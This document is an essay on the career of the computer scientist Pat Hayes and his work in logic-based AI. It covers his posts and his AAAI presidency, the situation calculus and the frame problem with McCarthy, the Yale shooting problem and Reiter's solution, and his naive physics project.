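# Pat Hayes: his career and work in artificial intelligence

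## Posts, offices and honors from Cambridge to Pensacola

Patrick J. Hayes (born 1944) is a British computer scientist who moved to the United States in 1981 and helped establish the use of formal logic in artificial intelligence. He is best known for a 1969 paper with John McCarthy on how a program might reason about action, and for "naive physics", his project to express everyday knowledge of the physical world in logic. He later worked on RDF, a standard for stating facts on the web. From 1991 to 1993 he was president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which was renamed the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in 2007. He has been an emeritus scientist at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) in Pensacola, Florida, since 2009.

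Most of this work belongs to knowledge representation, the part of AI that writes facts in a form from which a program can draw conclusions. A page of English holds plenty of facts, but a program that reasons by rules needs sentences with a fixed meaning and a mechanical way of getting from some of them to others. Hayes usually worked in first-order logic, a formal language of objects, properties, relations and the words "all" and "some", with exact rules of inference. In that language "all men are mortal" becomes

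∀x (Man(x) → Mortal(x))

or, read aloud, "for every x, if x is a man, then x is mortal". Add Man(Socrates), and the rules yield Mortal(Socrates). The program needs no acquaintance with Greek philosophers to take this step. The inference depends only on the shape of the sentences, and it would go through just as well for robots and rust.

Before writing such sentences, people have to decide what kinds of things to describe. An ontology is an explicit list of the kinds of things a formal description assumes to exist, and of their relations. The Socrates example needs only individuals and two properties that they may have. Everyday matters are harder. A journey, for example, can be treated as a thing in its own right, with a beginning and a duration, or only as the change from being in one city to being in another. First-order logic can accommodate either choice, but "the journey was slow" is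 much easier to state under the first. Hayes spent a good part of his career on choices of this kind.

### Posts

| Years | Institution | Post |
|---|---|---|
| to 1966 | University of Cambridge | BA in mathematics |
| to 1973 | University of Edinburgh | PhD in artificial intelligence |
| 1973–80 | University of Essex | Academic post in computer science |
| 1981–85 | University of Rochester | Luce Professor of Cognitive Science |
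| 1985–87 | Schlumberger Palo Alto Research Center | Industrial research |
| 1987–90 | Xerox PARC, Palo Alto | Industrial research |
| 1985–94 | Stanford University, alongside other posts | Visiting scholar and consulting professor |
| 1991–92 | Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) | Director of the CYC-West project |
| 1992–96 | University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign | Research professor |
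| 1996–2009 | IHMC | Senior research scientist, emeritus since 2009 |
| 1996–2001 | University of West Florida, alongside IHMC | John C. Pace Distinguished Scholar |

At Edinburgh, Hayes wrote his thesis on theorem-proving programs under Bernard Meltzer. Its title refers to semantic trees, which test whether a conclusion follows by checking whether the premises could be true and the conclusion false. To test whether "Socrates is mortal" follows from "All men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man", the denial "Socrates is not mortal" is added to the premises. The tree then branches on each basic fact, true on one side and false on the other. If Socrates is not a man, the second premise is false. If he is a man and mortal, the denial is false, and if he is a man but not mortal, the first premise is false. Every branch ends in a contradiction, so the three sentences cannot all be true, and the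 conclusion follows.

With more premises the tree can grow enormously, sometimes without end, and the program has to search for a way to close it. Hayes wanted to know why the field kept returning to this problem of search. In the abstract of his doctoral thesis, *Semantic trees*, Hayes (1973) told readers not to expect many new results. He described the thesis as a work of "consolidation and entrenchment rather than of extension" and devoted much of it to re-examining the field's presuppositions.

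The thesis, *Semantic trees*, is best dated to 1973, though some references give 1975. Edinburgh's repository lists 1973 as the year of issue, as does a library copy of the British record, and the date fits his move to Essex that year.

His doctoral students include Jörg Siekmann, who became a leading figure in German research on automated deduction, and Anthony Cohn, who went on to the University of Leeds and stayed close to Hayes's interests. In 1992, while Hayes was president of AAAI, its national conference included a paper by Cohn and two Leeds colleagues on simulating physical processes with a logic of space and time. Cohn edited the association's book imprint, AAAI Press, from 2004 to 2016.

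The Rochester chair spanned three departments (computer science, philosophy and psychology), and Hayes also chaired the university's Cognitive Sciences Cluster. In 1985 he left for California, where he worked at the Palo Alto research center of Schlumberger, an oilfield services company, and at Xerox PARC, the copier company's laboratory in the same city. PARC then had one of the densest concentrations of AI researchers outside a university. When AAAI named its first 74 Fellows in 1990, five of them worked there, including Hayes.

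Hayes briefly ran the West Coast branch of Cyc, Douglas Lenat's attempt to write down by hand the common-sense knowledge a program would need to reason about everyday life. Cyc was based at MCC, a research consortium of American computer and electronics firms. The job suited Hayes, who had been urging AI researchers to do something similar since the 1970s.

Throughout his years in California, Hayes held two positions at Stanford, as a visiting scholar at the Center for the Study of Language and Information and as a consulting professor of computer science. His main employer changed from MCC to Illinois in 1992, and Stanford was the only affiliation he held both before and after the move. That is probably why AAAI's *Organization of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence 1992 National Conference* (1992) lists him among the officials as "Patrick Hayes, Stanford University".

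At Illinois, he belonged to the computer science and philosophy departments and the Beckman Institute, the university's interdisciplinary research center. His work there included *A Catalog of Temporal Theories* (1995), a technical report on the different ways of describing time in logic.

The University of Manchester's *About the Speaker*, a short biography for a talk, dates Hayes's last move, to IHMC, to 2006. That cannot be right, because in *Research Interests and Selected Papers of Patrick Hayes*, a July 1998 page on the institute's site, he described work already under way there, including a project with a start date of May 1, 1997. The Manchester date may be a slip for 1996. WordDisk's *Institute for Human and Machine Cognition* also lists him among the early researchers at the institute, which Kenneth Ford, Alberto Cañas and Bruce Dunn founded at the University of West Florida in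 1990.

The 1998 page is also the best guide to what the job involved. The project of May 1997, funded by the US National Imagery and Mapping Agency, was an attempt to axiomatize the concepts people use when they think about geography. In another project, Hayes was trying to reconcile two ontologies of action. Traditional AI, he wrote, treated an event as a function from one state of the world to the next, while work on natural language and commercial models treated it as a process that fills an interval of time. He proposed to think of an action as occupying a four-dimensional volume of space and time. He was also working on the meaning of diagrams, the nature of expertise, and the question of what makes something a computer, to which he thought nobody had yet given a fully satisfactory answer.

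### Offices and honors

Hayes became secretary of AISB, the British Society for the Study of Artificial Intelligence and the Simulation of Behaviour, in 1968, five years before he had his doctorate, and held the post until 1979. He was chairman and a trustee of IJCAI, which runs the International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence, from 1980 to 1984. He was also an associate editor of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* from 1979 to 1986 and a governor of the Cognitive Science Society from 1983 to 1986, and is a charter fellow of that society. The University of Manchester biography again gets the order wrong, placing the AISB and IJCAI offices after his presidency of AAAI.

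AAAI lists Hayes as its president from 1991 to 1993. Presidents of the period also served two years as president-elect and two as past president, so he held one of the three posts from 1989 to 1995. He started the association's Fellows program in his first year as president-elect, as chair of the committee in 1989–90. He wrote in AAAI's announcement, in the winter 1990 issue of its quarterly, *AI Magazine*, that AI had no formal way of recognizing distinction. The association had about 13,000 members worldwide, and he expected the program to settle at between 200 and 300 Fellows. Members could qualify for the title, which brought no money, through technical work, long service to the profession or years spent in it.

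Only Fellows could sit on the committee that chose AAAI Fellows, and at first there were none, so AAAI held a special election from nominations by the members. The 74 people elected include McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon, Judea Pearl, Geoffrey Hinton and Hayes. The election chose Hayes, not the committee he chaired, though it looks a little awkward that he announced a list with his own name on it.

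### President of AAAI, 1991–93

Hayes took over from Daniel Bobrow, his former colleague at Xerox PARC, when the AI business was doing poorly. The best evidence about his term is the minutes of an executive council meeting at Stanford on March 25, 1993, which AAAI (1993) printed in *AI Magazine*. Norman Nielsen, the incoming treasurer, told the council that revenue from exhibitors had plummeted as companies turned to other areas, that magazine advertising had also fallen, and that membership had been declining for two years.

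The accounts for 1992 support what he said. The exhibition at that year's conference took in $273,000 and cost almost as much to put on. AAAI finished the year $175,442 ahead, but it would have run a deficit without the $464,845 it made from interest, dividends and profits on the sale of securities. It was in no danger of closing, since it had a fund of nearly $7 million, and it could still afford to give away about $200,000 in grants and scholarships.

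AAAI responded in part by courting business more directly. In a 1990 survey, members had asked for more practical and industrial content. In July 1993, AAAI held a new meeting in Washington, "Intelligent Systems at Work Today", alongside its scientific conference. The new meeting absorbed AAAI's existing applications conference. Simon gave a joint keynote. Hayes told the press that AI's success in organizations made this the perfect time for such a venture, and spoke of "cross-pollination of ideas, problems and solutions" between scientists and companies. The council's discussion was less optimistic. The program chair of the applications conference reported a significant drop in submissions and thought academic procedures for choosing papers were not working for industrial authors.

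Hayes also wanted to reach government, and had hoped to hold a special program for federal agencies during the Washington conference. A committee under Peter Friedland of NASA concluded that a worthwhile program would take six months to a year to prepare, and that July was a bad month for reaching officials. The council settled for a lunch, which Hayes agreed to organize, where AAAI members and government representatives would begin a short statement of how AI bore on national science and technology policy. Members had also been pressing AAAI to take more of a lead, and Hayes undertook to write, with others, a broader "vision statement" covering both the science and the engineering of the field. Reports to government followed in 1994 and 1995 under his successor, Barbara Grosz, but it is unclear how much the lunch contributed to them.

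Other people were responsible for some of what AAAI did during Hayes's term. At the 1992 conference in San Jose, Thomas Dean of Brown University chaired AAAI's first robot competition, which had eleven entries and was won by a team from the University of Michigan, and Joseph Bates of Carnegie Mellon chaired an exhibition of art made with AI. Edward Feigenbaum brought the council a proposal to help pay for a new award in memory of Newell, and the council gave $40,000 over four years. Hayes himself often acted more as a go-between. He reported that the Robotic Industries Association was willing to lend its name to the next robot contest, and he represented AAAI on the board of the Computing Research Association, where the council asked him to stay until he had completed a standard term.

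He seems to have left no presidential address. AAAI invites each president to give one, but its collection has none between Bobrow's in 1990 and Grosz's in 1994. The program of AAAI's *Tenth National Conference on Artificial Intelligence* lists Oliver Selfridge, a pioneer of machine learning, as the opening plenary speaker at San Jose. The collection also has no address by Patrick Winston, president from 1985 to 1987. Hayes and Ford launched their mock prize for bad arguments against AI in *AI Magazine* in 1995, when Grosz's term was ending and Hayes was past president. Some accounts wrongly date this and his other best-known polemics of the decade to his presidency.

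## Reasoning about action in logic, with John McCarthy

When Hayes started his doctorate in October 1967, Edinburgh was perhaps the busiest center of AI research outside the United States. Most of the work took place in Donald Michie's Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception. Hayes joined a smaller group, Bernard Meltzer's Metamathematics Unit, which worked on programs that prove theorems. Robert Kowalski, later a founder of logic programming, arrived as a student at the same time. In *The Early Years of Logic Programming*, Kowalski (1988) calls Hayes his closest friend at the university.

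How Hayes came to work with John McCarthy is less clear. McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" and invented the programming language Lisp, was at Stanford. The Communications of the ACM obituary *John McCarthy, 1927–2011* describes Hayes as McCarthy's former research assistant, and Kowalski mentions a "second visit" by Hayes to Stanford, which implies an earlier one. Hayes and McCarthy's joint paper acknowledges money from both the Pentagon's research agency and Britain's Science Research Council, which would fit a British student having spent time in California.

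The paper appeared in 1969 in the fourth volume of *Machine Intelligence*, the proceedings of workshops that Michie had founded. Hayes also had a second paper in the book, written with Kowalski, about semantic trees. He did not receive his doctorate until four years later.

### Semantic trees and the trouble with search

Hayes and Kowalski applied semantic trees to clauses. A clause is a list of alternatives joined by "or", at least one of which has to be true. To find out whether the clauses "P or Q", "not P" and "not Q" can all be true together, one branches on P, and then on Q where necessary.

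| Branch | Clause it contradicts |
|---|---|
| P true | not P |
| P false, Q true | not Q |
| P false, Q false | P or Q |

As in the Socrates example, every branch ends in a contradiction, so the clauses cannot all be true. The first branch did not need to include Q, because P had already led to a contradiction.

The tree also shows why resolution works as a rule of proof. Alan Robinson, who spent a sabbatical in Meltzer's unit, had invented the rule. It takes two clauses, one containing a statement and the other its negation, removes that pair, and joins what is left. From "P or Q" and "not Q" it yields "P". Once "P" is added to the list, the branch on which P is false ends without the split on Q. Resolving "P" with "not P" then leaves an empty clause, which cannot be true, and the tree has shrunk to its root. The same procedure turns any finite closed tree into a proof. Resolution is therefore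 complete, meaning that whenever a set of clauses cannot all be true, some resolution proof will show it.

A clause with variables can stand for infinitely many clauses about particular cases, as a clause about every number does. But if the clauses cannot all be true, some finite set of particular cases is already contradictory, and a finite tree is enough to show the contradiction. Kowalski (1970) used semantic trees in *Studies in the Completeness and Efficiency of Theorem-Proving by Resolution* to prove that several restricted forms of resolution are complete, and thanked Hayes for "many hours of rewarding collaboration and criticism".

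Completeness guarantees that a proof exists, but not that a program will find it quickly, and the resolution programs of the time were very slow. At MIT, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert argued for putting knowledge into procedures instead of handing sentences to a general-purpose prover, and their student Carl Hewitt designed a language, Planner, based on this idea. Hayes learned about Planner at Stanford and came home disillusioned with resolution, according to Kowalski (2024), in *The Marseille-Edinburgh Connection*. Hayes and Kowalski had been writing a textbook, and their lecture notes for it ran to 105 pages by March 1971, but Hayes now wanted to rewrite most of it, so they abandoned it. He and Bruce Anderson wrote "The Logician's Folly", an attack on the idea that one uniform proof procedure could do everything.

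Hayes continued to work with logic, though, and began to argue that computation is controlled deduction, in which a program consists of logical sentences and instructions for how the prover should draw conclusions from them. In 1972 Kowalski wrote to Edinburgh from Marseille, where he and Alain Colmerauer's group were developing the ideas behind the logic programming language Prolog. Hayes objected that Kowalski seemed to be taking credit for his idea. Kowalski acknowledges that Hayes made the argument first and "received little credit for his ideas".

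The two ideas differed slightly, however. Prolog's search method is fixed, so a programmer who wants a faster program rewrites the sentences. Hayes wanted to keep the sentences as they were and change the directions for the search. That preference is natural for someone who thinks of the sentences as a description of the world, and he had spent his first collaboration with McCarthy working out what such a description should contain.

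### What a program must know before it acts

McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, divide intelligence into two parts. The epistemological part is a representation of the world from which the solutions to problems follow. The heuristic part is the mechanism that finds those solutions and decides what to do. They thought most AI research had gone into the heuristic part, and their paper deals only with the epistemological part. To separate the two, they imagine a "Missouri program", whose motto is "Show me". The program checks the experimenter's proof that some plan will work and acts if the proof is correct, but it never looks for a plan itself.

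A representation can be true to the world and still be useless for reasoning about action. Physicists may describe a gas as a swarm of particles, each with a position and a velocity, but nobody has ever measured them all, and what people know is the gas's temperature and pressure. McCarthy and Hayes call a representation "metaphysically adequate" if the world could have that form, and "epistemologically adequate" if a person or machine can use it to express the facts they have. A description of the universe as particles is metaphysically adequate but gives no practical way to say that dogs chase cats.

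They also considered avoiding these philosophical problems by evolving intelligent programs through random mutation in a demanding environment. They thought this might work, though it had had little success so far. But they considered it dangerous, because nobody would know how the resulting program worked, and it "might get out of control".

Their own method became known as the situation calculus. McCarthy had introduced an early version in *Situations, Actions, and Causal Laws* (1963), and the joint paper replaced it. A situation is the complete state of the universe at an instant. No one could write down a complete situation, so a program has only some facts about it. A program can also reason about situations that will never occur. For example, a Mr. Smith can work out enough about the situation in which he sells his car for $250 to decide against selling.

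Facts that vary from one situation to another are fluents. Formally, a fluent is a function that takes a situation and gives back a value, so raining(x, s) is true if it is raining at place x in situation s. Actions come in through another function: result(p, σ, s) is the situation that results when person p carries out action σ, starting in situation s. With these, McCarthy and Hayes can write down what it takes to open a safe. With the symbols renamed for easier reading, their rule is

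at(p, safe, s) ∧ has(p, key, s) ∧ fits(key, safe) → open(safe, result(p, unlock(safe, key), s))

If p is at the safe and has a key that fits it, then the safe is open in the situation that results when p unlocks it with that key. The symbol ∧ means "and".

A combination lock is a harder case. Dialing the right combination opens the safe whether or not anyone knows it is right, so the rule for the lock does not need to mention knowledge. But a person p who does not know the combination cannot carry out the plan. McCarthy and Hayes therefore added a separate term for p's idea of the combination, and said that p knows the combination when the two are equal. They admitted this was a makeshift. Still, it let them handle plans that include finding something out, which the 1963 version could not handle, and plans that repeat a step, such as walking 17 blocks south and then turning right.

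### The telephone call and the frame problem

In one of these plans, person p telephones q by looking up q's number in the phone book and then dialing it. The premises seem sufficient. At the start p has a phone book and a telephone, q is at home, and the book lists q. Anyone who looks up a listed number then knows it. If q is at home, and p has a telephone and dials q's number, they will be in conversation.

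The conclusion does not follow. Looking up the number in the starting situation, s₀, leads to a new situation, s₁, in which p dials. The rule for dialing requires q to be at home in s₁, but the premises only put q at home in s₀. In first-order logic, s₀ and s₁ are just two different objects, and a fact about one implies nothing about the other, so the premises do not even rule out that looking up a number makes telephones disappear.

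It is easy to patch this. McCarthy and Hayes rewrite the premise about looking up a number so that it also states that q stays where q was and that p keeps what p had. They call the additions "quite ad hoc", and the trouble is how many of them a larger description would need. With n actions and m fluents there may be as many as m × n facts of the form "this action does not change that fluent". Ten actions and 20 fluents give

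10 × 20 = 200

If each action changes two of the fluents, 180 of those pairs still need a sentence stating that the action leaves the fluent unchanged. McCarthy and Hayes called this the frame problem and the sentences frame axioms. The problem also arises in stacking blocks. To build a tower by putting B on C and then A on B, a program has to infer that moving B leaves A where it was.

They suggested three possible solutions. One was to gather fluents into a "frame" and treat an action like an assignment in a programming language, which changes the variable it names and leaves the others alone. Another, which borrowed from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's work on hypothetical reasoning, was to assume that every fact carries over to the new situation and, if this produces a contradiction, remove facts until it is gone. The third was to add words such as "normally" to the logic, so that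 a program could conclude that something was probably true as long as its existing information did not rule this out.

They also wanted "normally" because no list of exceptions could ever be complete. The page with q's number might be missing, p might be blind, or the telephone company might have printed the wrong number. McCarthy later called this the qualification problem. Unlike the frame problem, it concerns whether an action will work at all, but a logic of what is normally the case promised to deal with both. The two men warned that these ideas were "very tentative and may prove useless".

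### A shooting at Yale, and Reiter's answer

Researchers spent much of the following two decades on the third suggestion. In ordinary logic, adding a premise never takes away a conclusion. But a reasoner who assumes that q is still at home must be able to drop that assumption on hearing the front door slam, which requires a nonmonotonic logic. In McCarthy's version, circumscription, a conclusion follows if it is true in every interpretation of the premises that keeps abnormal events to a minimum. In the 1980s he applied circumscription to the frame problem by counting any change in a fluent as abnormal, so that things would stay as they were unless the premises forced them to change.

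Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott of Yale found that this gives the wrong answer in a very simple case, which they set out at length in *Nonmonotonic Logic and Temporal Projection* (1987). Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man who is alive. The premises state that loading makes the gun loaded and that firing a loaded gun at him kills him. They say nothing about waiting. Two courses of events fit:

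| | After waiting | After shooting | Abnormal change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | gun loaded, man alive | man dead | he dies during the shooting |
| Unexpected | gun unloaded, man alive | man alive | the gun unloads itself during the wait |

Apart from the loading of the gun, each course of events includes one unavoidable abnormal change. In the expected course the man dies, and in the unexpected one the gun becomes unloaded before the shot. Minimizing abnormality gives no reason to prefer the expected course, so the reasoner cannot conclude that the man dies. People reject the unexpected course because nothing caused the gun to unload, but the premises left causes out. Hanks and McDermott showed that other leading nonmonotonic logics had the same difficulty. Vladimir Lifschitz and others soon fixed the example by stating explicitly which actions cause which changes.

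Raymond Reiter's solution of 1991, which built on work by Edwin Pednault, Andrew Haas and Lenhart Schubert, needs no special logic for persistence. His idea was to organize the axioms by fluent. For each fluent he wrote one "successor-state axiom", which gives all the conditions under which it will be true after an action. For the gun and the man, leaving out who does what, the axioms are

loaded(result(a, s)) ↔ a = load ∨ (loaded(s) ∧ a ≠ shoot)

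alive(result(a, s)) ↔ alive(s) ∧ ¬(a = shoot ∧ loaded(s))

Here ↔ means "if and only if", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The gun is loaded after an action if the action was loading it, or if it was already loaded and the action was not shooting. Waiting is not shooting, so the gun stays loaded without anyone having to write an axiom about waiting, and the man dies.

For 20 fluents and ten actions, Reiter's method needs 20 of these axioms, ten more to specify when each action is possible, and a statement that actions with different names are different actions. This makes roughly 30 axioms, whereas the old method could need 200 for non-effects alone.

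The saving depends on the "only if". Whoever writes the axiom for a fluent is asserting that it lists every way the fluent can change. That is reasonable for a toy gun but less so for a house with other people in it. Side effects also have to be written in by hand. If moving a wagon moves whatever is on it, the axiom for each thing's position must include that effect. In its basic form the method also assumes that actions have definite outcomes and happen one at a time, so q cannot leave while p is looking through the phone book. Later researchers relaxed several of these restrictions. By then Hayes had moved entirely from situations to histories, which are bounded pieces of space and time.

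So the frame problem as McCarthy and Hayes posed it has a good solution wherever someone can list the causes of change. Reiter acknowledged this limit by calling his solution simple "(sometimes)" in the title of his paper.

### Whose frame problem?

By the 1980s, philosophers were using the name "frame problem" for a broader problem. In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), Daniel Dennett describes a robot, R1, whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. R1 pulls out the wagon holding the battery. It knows the bomb is on the wagon too, but fails to infer that the bomb will come out with the battery. The designers then build a second robot that checks the consequences of its actions. It proves that moving the wagon will not change the color of the walls, and is starting a proof about how many times the wheels will turn when the bomb goes off. A third robot, built to ignore irrelevant consequences,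 sits outside the room, still identifying thousands of consequences to ignore.

Jerry Fodor had raised a similar question in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), asking how a robot's program determines which beliefs to reconsider once the robot has begun to act. He thought the answer might depend on anything the robot believed. By 1987 he was calling the frame problem "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". Sperber and Wilson describe this as the "loosest and grandest reinterpretation of all" in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory* (1996).

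Hayes replied in "What the Frame Problem Is and Isn't", a chapter in Zenon Pylyshyn's collection *The Robot's Dilemma* (1987), where he wrote that Fodor didn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas. He insisted that the problem was about description. There ought to be an economical way to state what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves unchanged, but there did not seem to be one. He pointed out that 100 actions and 500 changeable properties might require 50,000 frame axioms. He treated how a mind decides what is worth thinking about as a separate problem.

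Hayes was plainly right about the original meaning. R1 missed something that its action did change, so its mistake isn't an example of the 1969 problem. The second robot is closer because it considers what stays the same, but it can prove everything it needs to prove and fails because it runs out of time. In the terms of the 1969 paper, the missing sentence in the telephone example is an epistemological failure, while the robot's failure is heuristic. Reiter's axioms supply the missing sentence, but they would not stop the robot from reasoning about the walls.

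Fodor had a better argument than the slogan about Hamlet. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his refrigerator is switched on. Switching it on then turns every particle in the universe into a fridgeon, so it is no longer true that most actions leave most things alone. The assumption that things stay put works only for a sensible choice of fluents, and logic alone does not determine that choice. Fodor was right about this, but the two problems are still different, because people who write axioms for robots choose sensible fluents, such as the position of a telephone, and they still had the frame problem.

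Dennett conceded that he had appropriated the term, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* recounts, but still maintained that AI had discovered "a new, deep epistemological problem". McCarthy took the matter more calmly than Hayes. In February 1985, in notes on a paper by Dennett, he wrote that Dennett seemed to use "frame problem" for the general problem of expressing what follows from actions and events. McDermott called this the prediction problem, which McCarthy thought was a good name.

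## Writing down common-sense knowledge, from naive physics to web standards

When Hayes moved to Essex in 1973, logic was becoming less popular in AI, and many researchers blamed it for the slowness of theorem-proving programs. The leading alternative came from Minsky, who proposed in 1974 that knowledge is organized in "frames". A frame describes a typical thing or occasion and has slots for the details. A frame for a birthday party might have slots for the guests, the cake and the presents, with a usual value, or default, for any slot left empty.

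Hayes replied in "In Defence of Logic", a paper for the 1977 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. He thought the critics had confused logic with one way of using it. Logic defines what sentences mean and which conclusions follow from them, but programmers can store the sentences however they like and draw the conclusions in any order. He also criticized the new notations because their inventors explained them by describing what a program did with them, so nobody could tell whether two notations expressed the same thing or whether a program's conclusions were correct.

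### What a notation means

Model theory is the mathematical account of what a formal sentence means, given by the conditions under which it is true. Take two sentences about stacking:

on(A, B)

∀x ∀y (on(x, y) → ¬on(y, x))

The first sentence means that A is on B, and the second means that no two things are each on the other. An interpretation consists of a collection of things, a choice of one of them for each name, and a list of the pairs for which "on" holds. Suppose the collection is two wooden blocks, a red one for A and a blue one for B, and the only pair on the list is (red, blue). The first sentence is true because that pair is on the list, and the second is true because (blue, red) is not. An interpretation that makes every sentence true is a model of those sentences, and a conclusion follows from them if it is true in all their models.

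Both sentences are still true if A is the number 2, B is the number 1, and "on" means "is one greater than". Nothing in them concerns blocks, and the word "on" is only a hint to the human reader. To exclude the numbers, someone has to add sentences about weight, support and what happens when the lower block is pulled away.

In "The Logic of Frames" (1979), Hayes applied this test to Minsky's proposal. A frame for houses with a slot for the kitchen amounts to a sentence such as

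∀x (House(x) → ∃y KitchenOf(y, x))

where ∃y means "there is some y". Filling the slot for a particular house adds a plain fact about that house. Hayes concluded that most of "frames" was just a new syntax for parts of first-order logic. Later researchers did use first-order logic to give frames an exact meaning, according to *Frame-Based Systems*, an encyclopedia article, which also credits frames with principles of organization that object-oriented programming languages adopted. Hayes's argument does not count against that achievement, since a new syntax can be a very good way to arrange facts.

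Defaults fit Hayes's account less well because they are nonmonotonic. A program that assumes there is a cake has to drop the assumption when it learns that there isn't one. Hayes thought a default was partly a statement about the program's own knowledge, roughly "there is a cake unless I have information to the contrary". McCarthy disliked the idea of a language that refers to its own expressions. He told Hayes in 1978 that even a dog can handle defaults, so the mechanism should be elementary.

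### The Naive Physics Manifesto

Hayes had defended logic as a language, and he now wanted people to write something substantial in it. He circulated "The Naive Physics Manifesto" in 1978 and published it in 1979. The phrase "naive physics" is older than AI. *Naive Physics*, an essay on the philosophical and psychological background, identifies a possible first use in the letters of the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler and criticizes AI researchers for neglecting this earlier work.

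The Manifesto begins by criticizing toy problems, which are set in the small artificial worlds where researchers tried out their programs. A toy world of blocks needs only a few concepts and axioms, so almost any notation will work. Its designer can also take shortcuts that would fail if the blocks got wet or the table tipped over. Hayes did not think that combining such exercises would ever produce common sense, because each one simplifies the world in its own way.

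His second premise came from model theory. Two sentences about "on" can be true of numbers as well as blocks, so a theory has to connect each concept to many others to tell them apart. Hayes called this density, meaning a high ratio of facts to concepts. Facts about support bring in weight, and facts about weight bring in effort, so a dense theory has to be large. Hayes expected the growth to slow eventually, as more of the new facts could be stated with concepts already in the theory. McCarthy warned that with badly chosen concepts it might never slow.

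The third premise was the most controversial. Hayes wanted the theory largely finished before anyone built a program to use it. A programmer may distort the representation of the world to make a program run in a reasonable time, and once the program works, Hayes wrote, it is "perilously easy to conclude" that the representation must be more or less right. He believed that content could be separated from implementation in this way, but admitted that this was "by no means absolutely obvious".

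Hayes asked for four things:

| Requirement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Thoroughness | The theory covers the whole range of everyday physical phenomena |
| Fidelity | It describes them in reasonable detail |
| Density | It has many facts for each concept |
| Uniformity | It uses one formal framework throughout |

He preferred first-order logic but would accept any notation with a clear interpretation. He chose physics partly because people agree about it more than about most subjects. He proposed dividing the work into "clusters" of closely connected concepts, such as support, liquids, measuring scales, and inside and outside. Each member of a committee would take a cluster, and the committee would meet from time to time to fit the pieces together. Hayes thought the members would know when they had found a good cluster, because "assertions suggest themselves faster than one can write them down".

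That is a sign of progress, but hardly a test of success. McCarthy suspected that the lack of clear criteria was one reason so few people worked on formalizing common sense. He proposed that the conclusions people draw should follow from reasonable axioms, by proofs that look like reasonable versions of informal thinking. The second version of the Manifesto (1985) gives more attention to model theory as a check. If the axioms have a model much simpler than the physical world, they leave something out. This check can expose a gap, but it can't show that the axioms match what people believe.

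Settling what people believe is also hard. Hayes once spent two hours debating whether a picture hanging on the wall of a room is in the room. He called naive physics "pre-Galilean" and remembered the shock of learning Newton's laws of motion at 11. He wanted the theory to distinguish falling, which just happens, from throwing, which takes effort, even though the distinction does not fit the conservation of energy. But some common beliefs are wrong. The psychologist Michael McCloskey found that many people expect a ball leaving a curved tube to keep curving. A faithful account of the naive mind should include that belief, but a robot would do better without it.

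### Histories and a spilled cup

The Manifesto also replaced the situation calculus, in which every situation covers the whole universe. If two people agree to meet again in a week and one of them goes to San Francisco, everything either of them does in the meantime produces a new situation for both. A reasoner therefore has to put the events of two unrelated weeks into a single sequence.

Hayes proposed to reason about histories. A history is a bounded piece of space and time in which something happens, such as pouring a cup of water. Each traveler's week is a separate history, and the two meet only at the beginning and the end. Histories that never touch do not affect each other, so one no longer needs most of the frame axioms, the sentences about what an action leaves unchanged.

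McCarthy had doubts about this as well. He pointed out that it still makes sense to ask where one traveler was when the other reached San Francisco, even if nobody needs the answer. He also imagined that he and Hayes were talking by telephone between Stanford and Essex while two of their colleagues did the same. The conversations are separate, but not because they are in different places. Yoav Shoham and McDermott found a further difficulty in 1988. To use the rule about histories that don't touch, a reasoner must first know how far each one extends. That requires predicting how long things will stay as they are, so histories leave part of the frame problem unsolved.

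Hayes tried out the idea in "Naive Physics I: Ontology for Liquids", which he wrote in 1978 and published in 1985. Liquids are hard to represent because they do not come in separate objects. "The coffee in the cup" can mean whatever coffee the cup holds, including a refill, or a particular quantity that still exists after it is spilled. A river persists although its water is always changing, so Hayes needed both ways of identifying a liquid. He also sorted liquids by whether they are in bulk or divided into drops, whether they are still or moving, and whether they are in a container, on a surface or unsupported. A pond is a still bulk of liquid in a container, and rain is divided, moving and unsupported.

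Water poured from a cup onto a table then becomes a chain of histories. At first the water is contained, with solid walls around it and an open top. When someone tilts the cup far enough, the water reaches the lip and a falling history begins, with the lip at its top and the table at its bottom. A rule of the kind the theory needs is, in simplified notation,

∀h (Falling(h) → ∃k (Receiving(k) ∧ atBottom(k, h)))

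Every history in which liquid falls has another history at its bottom, in which something receives the liquid. Here the tabletop receives it. Since a tabletop has no rim to hold the water, the water spreads and wets the surface. If it reaches the edge, it is unsupported again, a second falling history begins, and the same rule requires something below to receive the water. The reasoner doesn't need to know the water's volume or solve an equation to conclude that the floor will get wet. It also needs no axiom about the plates in the next room, because the water's histories never reach them.

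Hayes deliberately did not distinguish mass from volume, because he considered the distinction too sophisticated for naive physics. The paper is still the best argument for his project, since it derives useful predictions from common knowledge that almost nobody had written down.

Few people followed it, however. The committee never met, and perhaps a dozen researchers did anything similar over the next twenty years, usually with a much smaller target. Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London worked on a problem about cracking an egg into a bowl. In *An Attempt to Formalise a Non-Trivial Benchmark Problem in Common Sense Reasoning*, he wrote "in the spirit of" the Manifesto and complained that researchers were inventing logics without using them to describe anything. Twenty-five years after Hayes published his paper, Davis (2010), in *Pouring Liquids*, produced a first-order theory that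 supports one inference about slowly moving containers, that liquid can be poured from one into another, given only rough information about their shapes and movements. Histories did stay in use, and are among the basic terms of the language that Davis and Marcus, in *Commonsense Reasoning about Containers using Radically Incomplete Information*, used to reason about containers and their contents.

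People may not reason about pouring mainly in sentences. *A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants judged how far a cup of marbles could tilt before the marbles fell out. A model that switches between simulating the tilt and applying a rule of thumb matched their answers better than earlier models. McCarthy had made a similar point to Hayes in 1978, saying that most conclusions about shape depend on observation and nonverbal internal models.

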